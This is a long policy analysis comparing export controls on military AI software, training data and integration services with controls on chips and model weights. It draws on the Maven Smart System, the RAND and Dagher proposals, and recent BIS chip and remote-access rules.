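# Export Controls on Military AI Software, Training Data and Integration Services Compared with Controls on Chips and Model Weights

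## The parts of a military AI system and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a company or person to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software, knowledge or services abroad. Governments have long used these laws to keep weapons, and the means of making weapons, away from particular countries, but have only recently applied them to AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips, which supply the processing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States wrote its first control on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, in January 2025, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Anyone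 who holds a model's weights can run the model.

An army that has chips and an AI model still needs software to gather reports from its sensors and present them to a commander, data to train the model to recognize a missile launcher from above, and engineers to connect all this to its radios and guns. These parts form the application layer, meaning the software, training data and services that turn a general AI model into a working military or surveillance system. Some specialists want governments to control this layer more tightly. Others would focus on chips or models instead, or would add no new controls on AI software and data. They disagree partly about facts, such as which parts are hardest for a buyer to get, and those facts are easier to judge by looking at a real system.

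### From camera to strike and back

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains in detail how it works, drawing on public demonstrations, a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and unpublished documents from Palantir, the data company that builds the system.

Suppose a drone films a truck parked under trees. The drone's camera is one of many sensors. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed Maven from 179 data sources, ranging from satellite images and ground radar to intercepted signals and written documents. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since.

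The film enters a data pipeline, the chain of steps that collects, cleans, labels and delivers data to a model. This involves more work than the AI does. Manufacturers gave many sensors their own data formats, so analysts used to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes paper printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the programme, said in March 2026 that people had spent about 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a rough estimate, but they fit the rest of the account.

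Next a computer-vision model, which finds objects in images, picks out the truck and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. Developers trained the model to do this on labelled imagery, meaning pictures in which people had marked and named the trucks. The analyst confirms or corrects the label. Without such a model, most film would go unwatched. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's images.

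By now a radar may also have tracked the truck, and a listening post may have picked up its radio. Data fusion combines these reports so that the commander sees one truck, not three. Maven shows the result on a single map. Fusion also helps forces keep track of their own units. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that US forces had struggled to see even their own positions on the battlefield because the navigation data came from several sources.

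The commander uses battle-management software, which shows what is happening, proposes or ranks actions, and passes orders to units and weapons. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and the software lists nearby aircraft and other weapons and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The interface also includes the positions of friendly forces and civilians. The user picks a weapon, orders the strike and watches the effect through the sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work previously required eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

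Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, sit on top of these functions. They let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of past detections, or request possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude had filled this role in Maven up to the time of CSIS's 2026 account, when the Pentagon was looking for replacements after a dispute with the company over limits on military use. Palantir says its software can work with many models, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, said that fitting another model into classified networks takes a lot of work and that he could not simply turn a few others on.

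In the last step, data from the strike goes back to the developers, who can retrain the vision model on new labelled examples made from the strike footage and the analyst's corrections. A model that has learned to find trucks in the desert may miss them in snow or under a new kind of netting, so this kind of system needs a steady supply of new data and updated versions.

The whole chain makes targeting faster. In a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that defence officials put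 the total at more than 2,000 within 96 hours. These figures measure staff, time or targets, and none of them shows how often the object inside the yellow box matched its label.

### Who built Maven and who uses it

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor soon afterwards. "Maven" strictly refers to the wider programme, which also produces models for recognising targets. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that uses those models. Terrill describes the platform as government-owned and Palantir-developed. Palantir describes it slightly differently in its own documents, saying that its commercial platform powers the system. Other firms' products also connect to it, and Palantir told reporters in 2024 that it intended to connect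 any new sensor or AI tool the government wanted to add.

The first large Maven contract, in May 2024, was worth $480 million over five years and covered five of the US military's combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, because it expected many more users, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and a memo from the deputy defence secretary made it a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it later had roughly 80,000, but that projection assumes Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months is correct.

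NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement from NATO's communications and information agency (NCIA), reports that the purchase took six months from requirement to acquisition and was among the fastest in NATO's history. A spokesperson for NATO's military headquarters told Janes, a defence publisher, that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition, and that nine member states were already contributing to operations with the software.

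NATO took longer to integrate the Maven Smart System than to buy it. Staff first used the system in an exercise in May 2025. That August, more than 100 people attended a training event in Norway, with one course for users and another for developers, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025). Palantir's engineers were working alongside NATO's programmers, analysts and data engineers, and the officer in charge was still looking ahead to the first real test. In March 2026, a year after the purchase, an admiral told Janes that NATO was still rolling the system out across its operational headquarters. The skilled work of connecting models, data, sensors and weapons for a customer, and keeping them working, is called integration services.

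Poland is the latest buyer of Maven. Its defence ministry signed the contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The contract runs for five years and costs $300 million, and the ministry lists logistics, cyberdefence, training, reconnaissance and command among the uses (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026, *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*). *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (Weeks, 2026) quotes the ministry as saying that the software will run inside the military's own closed infrastructure and that Palantir will have no access to the data or encryption keys and no remote access to the system. If this is accurate, neither Palantir nor the US government can remotely monitor how Poland uses the software, though both keep a say over anything Palantir supplies later.

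### How export controls work

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular thing to a particular recipient, usually for a stated purpose. Officials can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence can cover software, physical goods such as chips, or "technology", which in export law means only the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Technology includes blueprints and technical assistance, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, considers that AI algorithms, training data and finished models could conceivably fall under the term too. A government can also control services, meaning the help that its people give to foreigners.

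The United States divides export controls between two main sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover less sensitive military items and dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover arms and defence services. Most other exporting countries base their rules on lists that states agree on together. For conventional arms and dual-use goods, states do this through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its lists are not binding, but most members copy them into national law. Every member, including Russia, must agree to any change, and CSIS estimates that adding an entry can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also forbids aiming the lists at any one state.

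A control list describes items by their technical features, so a chip faster than the stated limit, for example, needs a licence. Software can be controlled because the list names it or because it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the performance that put the item on the list. National authorities differ in how strictly they interpret these phrases, as SIPRI notes, and exporters often find them hard to apply. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, which is important for open-weight models because anyone can download their weights.

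Other controls depend on who the customer is or what the item will be used for. US end-user controls work mainly through the Entity List, a register of companies, institutions and people abroad that BIS considers a threat to national security or foreign policy; exports to them need a licence. The oldest end-use controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A catch-all control requires a licence for an item that is not on any control list when the exporter knows, or the government has told it, that the item is going to a forbidden use or user. Under Wassenaar, the military catch-all applies only to countries under an arms embargo. CSIS found that US allies mostly lack the wider American tools. The European Union, for instance, has no equivalent of the Entity List and must use sanctions to stop sales to a particular company.

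Controls on services depend least on anything being shipped. Under what lawyers call the US Persons Rule, Americans may need a licence to help with certain projects abroad even when nothing they handle is controlled. For years the rule concerned weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS extended it to cover helping to make advanced chips in China, reasoning that such chips could support those weapons.

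Much of the application layer never passes through customs. An intangible transfer is an export with no shipment, such as a download, remote access or spoken advice. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the EAR that sets out what the rules cover, counts any transmission out of the country as an export, whatever the method. It also covers a "release", which happens when a foreigner learns controlled technology or sees controlled source code, either by looking at it or by talking or writing to someone who knows it. Handing over a password can also need a licence if the person doing so knows that it will lead to an unlicensed release. Unclassified files are exempt if they stay encrypted from end to end to an approved standard and the exporter does not deliberately store them in certain restricted countries. A company can therefore send its code through a foreign network without exporting it, as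 long as nobody else has the means to decrypt it.

An export can take place inside the United States. BIS's *Deemed exports* uses the term "deemed export" for sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person in the country. If a software firm in Ohio shows controlled source code to an engineer from abroad, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The firm needs a licence if sending the same code to that country would require one. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, so letting the engineer use the finished program is not a deemed export.

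US export controls also apply to some foreign-made goods. An item that contains controlled US parts or software can fall under the EAR when they make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few of the most restricted destinations. For some sensitive content, any amount is enough. The foreign direct product rule can cover even goods made entirely abroad if the maker used particular US technology, software or equipment to produce them.

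BIS's rules on software keys are directly relevant to a contract like Poland's. A key that starts or renews a customer's right to use a program falls under the same control as the program. If a customer bought the software without needing a licence and the government later imposes a licence requirement, perhaps by adding that customer to the Entity List, the next renewal key needs a licence.

### A buyer and its seven inputs

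Suppose a mid-sized state under no arms embargo wants a targeting-support system. It already has drones, radars, artillery and some capable programmers, though none of the programmers have built anything like Maven. It needs seven inputs to get from there to a working system.

| Input | What the buyer needs it for | How it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Running the models and retraining them | By freight, or as rented computing in a foreign data centre |
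| An open-weight model | Reading reports, answering questions, drafting options | As a free download |
| Labelled imagery | Teaching a vision model to recognise local vehicles and weapons | As a file transfer |
| Fusion software | Merging reports from many sensors into one picture | As a download or an installation on site |
| Battle-management software | Showing the picture, ranking actions, passing on orders | As an installation on the military's own network |
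| Integration engineers | Connecting all of the above to existing radios, sensors and guns | In person, by remote session or as advice |
| Updates | Retrained models, repairs, support for new sensors, renewed keys | As a download, or on a disk that someone carries into a closed network |

Only the chips are shipped as ordinary goods, and the buyer can rent computing instead. The buyer is also not under an embargo, so the Wassenaar catch-all for military use does not apply to it. A supplier in a country with only the standard rules therefore needs a licence for listed items but can sell the buyer anything else, unless weapons of mass destruction are involved. The United States could restrict more, for example by adding the buyer's procurement agency to the Entity List, but that would require a separate decision.

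### Dangerous uses and effective controls

SIPRI points out that states have not agreed which military and security uses of AI are dangerous enough to justify special export rules. Any comparison therefore has to begin by choosing some. Three uses come up most often in the debate. In AI-supported targeting, software nominates or ranks people and objects to strike. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets with no further human decision. Mass surveillance tracks whole populations rather than particular suspects.

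These dangerous uses are not necessarily unlawful. Maven supports targeting, and the governments that bought it regard it as a legitimate means of defence. Poland also plans to use it for logistics and training. Whether the same program counts as a dangerous capability or as lawful trade can therefore depend on the buyer. This makes the hypothetical buyer a difficult case, since it is not under an embargo but there is no guarantee that it will use the system well.

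The effectiveness of a control on any of the seven inputs depends on four measures. Delay is the extra time a buyer needs to get a working system because of the control. It has to be measured up to the point when soldiers are using the system, since NATO signed for Maven within six months and was still installing it a year later. The number of actors reached includes the states, companies and armed groups that the control slows, but not those that can buy elsewhere or build their own. Governments may reasonably differ over whether they prefer a control that delays one buyer by two years or one that delays twenty buyers by two months.

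The cost of detecting breaches is what officials must spend to discover that someone has broken the rule. Customs officers can open a crate of chips, but SIPRI says authorities have to rely on investigations and specialised audits, including digital forensics, to detect intangible transfers. It adds that some exporters do not know that they are exporters. Harm to lawful trade includes lost sales, slow licences, and research that people abandon because they cannot tell whether it needs permission. SIPRI believes controls could not cover every transfer of widely applicable data and models without seriously disrupting AI development and commerce. The measures often conflict, because a rule broad enough to slow many buyers will usually also catch more innocent ones and give inspectors more to check.

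## The case for controlling software, data and integration services

Supporters of tighter controls on the application layer believe the debate about AI and weapons has concentrated on the wrong things. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that discussion of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, has been overwhelmingly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says this focus has crowded out discussion of how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets.

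No single author defends the whole case for controlling the application layer. Pieced together from several, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General models and ordinary chips reach more buyers every year, and export controls can only slow this.
2. A general model is not a weapon until someone connects it to sensors, data and forces.
3. The software, data and skills needed to make that connection are scarcer than models and have fewer civilian uses.
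4. Governments should therefore concentrate their controls on this software, data and skilled work.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated assumptions, that officials can detect violations and that a buyer refused by one country will have trouble finding another supplier.

The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude in Maven and NATO's slow installation of the system are good evidence that a model is not a weapon by itself. Steckler (2026), a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, is still urging the Pentagon to set minimum requirements for integration across its systems. But the Pentagon and NATO are large organisations with old equipment and strict secrecy rules, and a smaller army might need much less integration work.

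The remaining inputs that are scarce are not necessarily the ones that lack civilian uses. Palantir says Maven runs on its ordinary commercial platform, so that software may be hard to replace and still have thousands of civilian uses. Footage of tanks under camouflage nets has few civilian uses, but an army with drones and a war nearby can collect its own.

### Do chips and models spread anyway?

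C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities in six cities bought restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The universities often bought them in large orders that included many other products, through regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's goods (C4ADS, *AI Chips Fact Sheet*, 2026). Models are even easier to transfer, and Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models have been catching up with closed American ones.

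However, recent evidence shows that government action can limit the spread of chips and models. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced another rule, and American AI companies were also clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the effect on those developers as severe. But these developers are trying to build some of the world's best general models, which takes enormous amounts of compute. An army needs far less to find trucks in drone footage, and the case for controlling the application layer depends only on ordinary chips and good-enough models being easy to get.

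BIS has accepted similar reasoning about drones. Since 13 August 2026, most drones that can fly for less than three hours have needed no licence for most destinations; the previous limit was 30 minutes. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), BIS considered the knowledge behind drones with more than an hour's endurance to be widespread, taught openly in universities and available in open-source communities. BIS concluded that the old controls were ineffective and burdened US companies disproportionately.

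The same rule casts doubt on the assumption that software is the scarce part, because it also lifted general restrictions on much civilian drone software, including updates to operating software (Global Sanctions, *BIS eases US export controls on drones*, 2026). BIS kept its controls on military end uses and end users, which still cover these drones and their software and technology (Federal Register, 2026). It can therefore still restrict a widely available product for particular customers and purposes.

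### Sytsma's economic model

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the US research institute RAND, provides the clearest theoretical support for controlling more than models. Counterproliferation here means keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from actors that a government does not trust. Sytsma starts by observing that once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to get cheaper because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

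In the model, an actor has a reason to acquire the capability when it is worth more to that actor than it costs. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability, and their number increasingly exceeds the number that the government will tolerate having it. Officials then have more actors to monitor. If this work grows beyond what the government can sustain, the controls fail, even though nobody has relaxed them.

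A hypothetical example, not taken from Sytsma, shows how long an export control might delay buyers. Suppose a capability costs $80 million today and the cost halves every year. An armed group willing to pay $10 million can afford it after three years. Now suppose an export control quadruples the cost to $320 million. The cost takes two years to fall back to $80 million, so the group waits five years instead of three. A richer buyer willing to pay $40 million waits three years instead of one, which is the same two-year delay.

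More generally, if the cost halves every year, a control that multiplies it by *k* causes a delay of log₂ *k* years. Doubling the cost causes a delay of one year, and a tenfold increase causes a delay of only a little over three. If the cost halved every six months, quadrupling it would cause a delay of one year.

The result is different if the control adds a fixed amount to the cost instead of multiplying it. A smuggler's fee that stayed at $20 million, however cheap the capability became, would permanently keep out the $10 million group. Sytsma concludes that export controls and rules on access to cloud computing gain a limited amount of time but may not contain the capability permanently. He does not consider failure inevitable, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and governments can influence most of them.

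He wants governments to use the time to develop safeguards and defences further downstream, focusing on the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm. He suggests these inputs may stay scarce and governable after the models no longer are. Another invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose a working system needs a model that costs $80 million and $20 million of data and integration, and only the price of the model halves each year. At first, a control that quadruples the price of the model adds $240 million to the total, while one that quadruples the price of data and integration adds $60 million. After two years, each control adds $60 million. After three, the control on the model adds $30 million, while the control on data and integration still adds $60 million.

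A buyer that can download a good enough open-weight model for free is already past that crossover. But the result depends on data and integration staying expensive. If AI coding tools make integration cheaper, controls on it will also become less effective over time.

Sytsma's argument about enforcement also supports these controls. He recommends methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors to monitor rises. Watching a few specialised suppliers could be one such method, since the number of suppliers need not grow with the number of potential customers. That advantage disappears if new suppliers are easy to set up.

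His downstream inputs include much more than exportable software, data and services. They would presumably include laboratory materials for a biological weapon and explosives for a drone attack. He also recommends defences, which may not restrict trade. A government could accept his whole model and still decide that export controls on battle-management software were a poor use of its time. The model is also deliberately simplified. It explains how falling costs put pressure on controls, but a government would need real figures for costs, buyers and enforcement to estimate how much delay a particular rule would cause.

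### Drones that need no advanced chip

In February 2026 RAND published a separate study of US export controls on AI and drones, subtitled *Interagency Challenges*. ChatGPT wrote the most detailed account of the study's argument about data, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *RAND's message is bracing*, so the details may be unreliable. According to that account, the RAND researchers observed that chip controls may miss many kinds of drone autonomy because the software often runs on hardware below the current thresholds. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover that hardware would presumably also restrict many ordinary electronic products.

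The researchers therefore considered military training data. A drone might need to learn to navigate while an enemy jams its GPS, to dodge fire, or to manoeuvre against an opponent. Few companies have a legitimate commercial need for such data, and a buyer may not find it on the normal market. A government might be able to control the data, and possibly the models trained on it, with less harm to civilian trade than controlling chips would cause.

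RAND seems to have been cautiously interested in this idea. ThinkTankWeekly's *Export Controls on Artificial Intelligence and Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2026), a short summary, lists a shift from widely available hardware towards military training data among the study's recommendations. But the ChatGPT account describes the idea as speculative and concerned with the future, and includes no data control in its list of RAND's main recommendations. The recommendations it lists are mostly meant to improve the existing system through more staff for BIS, clearer roles for the Commerce, Defense and State departments, better forecasting and faster changes to the rules.

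Those recommendations reflect the practical difficulty of regulating training data. BIS is short of money and staff for its present work, and it would also need new expertise. Officials would first have to define military data, then find ways to identify it and to recognise models trained on it.

The researchers also found that the US defence industry had no significant technological edge over its adversaries' industries in AI and drones, although the United States still led in some important areas. Strict controls might therefore weaken American companies and push allies to buy from China. This risk applies to software and data as much as to chips, so the study offers limited support for a large new set of controls on the application layer.

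### US training data in Chinese laboratories

A more immediate proposal concerns data that is not obviously military. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (September 2026), Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, called on the White House to stop US companies selling specialised training data to Chinese AI developers. Dagher points out that the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but almost no law governs these data sales.

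The data in question is made for training rather than copied from the internet, and much of it comes as reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and software scores its attempts. If a developer wants its model to do a banker's work, for example, a data company creates the bank's files and software, writes the tasks and sets the criteria for a good answer. For one recent set of tests, the data company Mercor hired 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience, and each spent five to ten days building simulated firms. The research group Epoch AI puts the price of one realistic copy of a workplace messaging program at around $300,000.

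Dagher argues that this work is hard to replace. He cites an industry count in which four US companies have more than 75 per cent of the market. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that the main difficulty was maintaining quality while producing more, because managing experts is harder than finding them. Customers also pay four or five times as much for exclusive access to an environment, which suggests they see an advantage in having data their rivals lack.

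#### How much do Chinese laboratories buy?

Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. Two entrepreneurs in the business told Forbes that they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). This second-hand estimate covers data labelling in general, with no separate figure for reinforcement-learning environments. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk recounts that, at a conference in Seoul, Tencent had a request ready for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems.

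For comparison, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading AI laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on data annotation. If both estimates are about right, the six Chinese laboratories together spend half as much with US vendors as one leading laboratory spends on annotation. The purchases may therefore matter little, or China may be getting a lot of help for a modest sum.

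In November the newsletter ChinaTalk named nine US-linked vendors in connection with work for Chinese laboratories, EconoTimes reported. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba, but its evidence varied between the companies and did not establish that all nine had sold environments. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that another vendor, Surge AI, sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a large part in improving two of the developers' models.

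There is one direct measurement of the effect of such data. Mercor used 1,928 tasks prepared by specialists to further train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the share the model solved at the first attempt rose from 16 to 27 per cent. Mercor sells this kind of data and published the result itself. Its guide does not mention a sale to Alibaba. Still, the improvement is large for fewer than 2,000 training tasks.

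#### What Dagher would change

Dagher wants to build on the Justice Department's Data Security Program, which restricts sales of Americans' personal data to China and other "countries of concern". President Biden ordered these restrictions in February 2024 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The programme excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so it leaves out much AI training data. Dagher thinks existing law lets the president close this gap, but doing so would take a new executive order and a new Justice Department rule.

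The new rule would ban direct sales to Chinese AI developers on a government list. For other customers, the vendor would have to find out who really owned the buyer and what the data was for, and would be liable if it ignored obvious warning signs. Dagher would exempt open-source environments and publicly available datasets because the emergency powers law does not let a president directly regulate "informational materials", and restrictions on publishing might violate the constitutional right to free speech. He therefore aims the rule at data as a service, which a company designs to a customer's specification.

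That choice may leave a gap. Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers, and reported that ready-made data may save Chinese laboratories time in testing training methods. Such datasets are neither public nor made to a customer's specification. The rule would need to cover private sales of standard products without becoming a general restriction on information.

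Dagher concedes that data is hard to control and that the flow to China will never stop completely. He points out that chips are smuggled too, and thinks that raising China's costs is worthwhile. He is more hopeful about enforcement than RAND's researchers were about military data, because the vendors serve only a handful of well-known customers and employ tens of thousands of contractors, any of whom could report a forbidden sale. An existing whistleblower scheme pays rewards of 10 to 30 per cent from a $300 million pool.

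The immediate harm to trade might be small. One US data vendor earned only about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from China, according to *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (People's Daily, 2026), a commentary from the state-run Global Times. The commentary responds to Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman who wants the vendors to choose between Chinese customers and US government contracts. McCaul objects that they sell American expertise to companies "tied to the Chinese military" (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*).

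#### Could China make its own?

Dagher's weakest point is probably his claim that China cannot easily replace the data. He quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who visited leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's. But the blogger bayesiansapien (2026), citing Lambert's essay on the trip, notes in *Lambert* that the laboratories prefer to build their own reinforcement-learning data rather than buy it, so China may have few data companies because its AI developers do the work in-house.

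China is also recruiting the necessary experts. According to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that pay teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals 100 to 500 yuan per task to show a model how they work. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in this kind of work. Chinese developers also use the output of American models as a substitute, training their own models on it in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 documents reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Dagher mentions this practice as a sign that China's data industry is immature, but it is also a way around the control he proposes, unless American companies manage to stop it.

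A ban could still be useful because doing the work at home takes labour and compute that China could use for something else, which is Dagher's fallback argument. But he doesn't estimate how many months a ban would delay a Chinese developer, so it is hard to compare his proposal with a chip control.

Hovde, who works on policy at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more hesitant about restricting sales. She noted in 2025 that several US companies already ran labelling operations in China to serve Chinese customers, partly because China's government can require its AI companies to use data processed on the mainland. Much of this lay outside BIS's authority, but some datasets might contain technology that is already export-controlled, and BIS might also have authority over the software tools that vendors sell with their data. She suggested that BIS study the industry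 before assessing whether new controls on advanced data-management software were needed. She warned that giving up control of the market to competitors would be as dangerous as losing access to data from certain regions or for certain uses of AI.

### Combat data is a different case

Dagher's proposal is in some ways closer to a chip control than to a control on the application layer. A simulated bank helps a developer build a better general model, but it does not teach the model to find artillery, and the Chinese army would still have to connect the finished model to its sensors and weapons. The reason to restrict the data is that better general models may make China stronger overall, including militarily. Environments for cybersecurity or biology could be more directly dangerous, as ChinaTalk suggested, but its investigation did not establish that the reported sales included either.

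Combat data, such as labelled footage of camouflaged launchers or recordings of drones flying under jamming, fits the original argument better. It helps turn a model into a military system, and a ban on exporting it would inconvenience few civilian businesses. It may also be easier to link to a particular weapon, because many arms makers collect and label their own training data or commission private datasets, according to SIPRI. Such a link makes it easier to show that the data is required for a controlled item, or that the resulting software is specially designed for one. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely meet the legal test.

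Dagher's evidence of scarcity does not apply to combat data, however. His figures describe a commercial market with a few large sellers, known prices and regular Chinese customers. Armies and arms makers produce much of their own combat data, so a control might stop few exports. It might also delay a buyer's first system more than its later ones, because an army already using a targeting system can collect new examples from its own operations, as US forces do with Maven.

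SIPRI's suggestions for the application layer depend less on a workable definition of military data. It proposes that states say more clearly which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as, possibly, integration into fully autonomous weapons. It also suggests adding particular technologies, such as facial recognition systems, to control lists, and extending military end-use controls beyond embargoed countries to other high-risk destinations and users. That extension could cover the mid-sized state that wants a targeting system and is under no embargo, but only if the exporting government were willing to treat it as high-risk.

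## The case for controlling chips instead

A company that sells targeting software or labelled footage keeps a copy, and the customer can make more. Supporters of chip controls therefore think it is better to restrict hardware. A chip is a physical object that officials can count, and only one customer can use it at a time. Very few companies can design or manufacture the best chips, so a government can restrict most of the world's supply by regulating those companies.

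Supporters also argue that a shortage of chips limits almost everything else a country can do with AI. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made this argument to the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) said that compute would probably decide the AI contest between the United States and China. Developers need it to train larger models, run more experiments and put the finished models to work. China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but its AI companies openly complain that they cannot get enough advanced chips.

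The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), another Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips could have supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of China's new capacity for training models in 2024, or between 1 and 30 per cent of its new capacity for running them.

Feith considers military and police uses as well as economic ones. He mentions Israel's strikes on individual Iranian leaders in 2025, and governments that track people through their voices, faces, purchases and medical records. But his testimony is almost entirely about China. Besides chips, he would restrict cloud access, the copying of American models through their outputs, and chip-making machinery. He thinks the machinery may matter most, and the researcher Carrick Flynn also wanted governments to prioritise it.

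### From October 2022 to the H200

BIS introduced broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main legal measure of a chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 100 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 800.

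In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. According to Feith, this seems to have accidentally opened a gap, because the rule had absorbed older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells, a generation of Nvidia chips more advanced than any the United States would sell to China. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

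Policy on direct sales to China also changed several times. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December it agreed to sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful, according to *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026).

The H200 rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It covers chips that score less than 21,000 TPP and fall below a limit on memory speed (Federal Register, 2026). Officials used to presume that they would refuse a licence for these chips, but now they consider each application to export them from the United States separately. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the product's US sales. An independent American laboratory must test samples before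 export. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

Tang and Tran report an estimate that these terms would let China buy just under a million H200s. They doubt that the United States could enforce the conditions once the chips were in China, where a buyer could pass them on or hide the real user behind a shell company. Feith said that no H200s had arrived by April 2026, but he thought this might be due as much to Chinese resistance as to American strictness. Beijing has reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones.

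### The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad

Chinese companies could also legally use American chips without importing them, by renting time on them in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in 2009, and reaffirmed it in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR.

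BIS narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026, when its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies of concern. A company falls into this group if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million TPP, counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. By Nvidia's published figures, an H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s.

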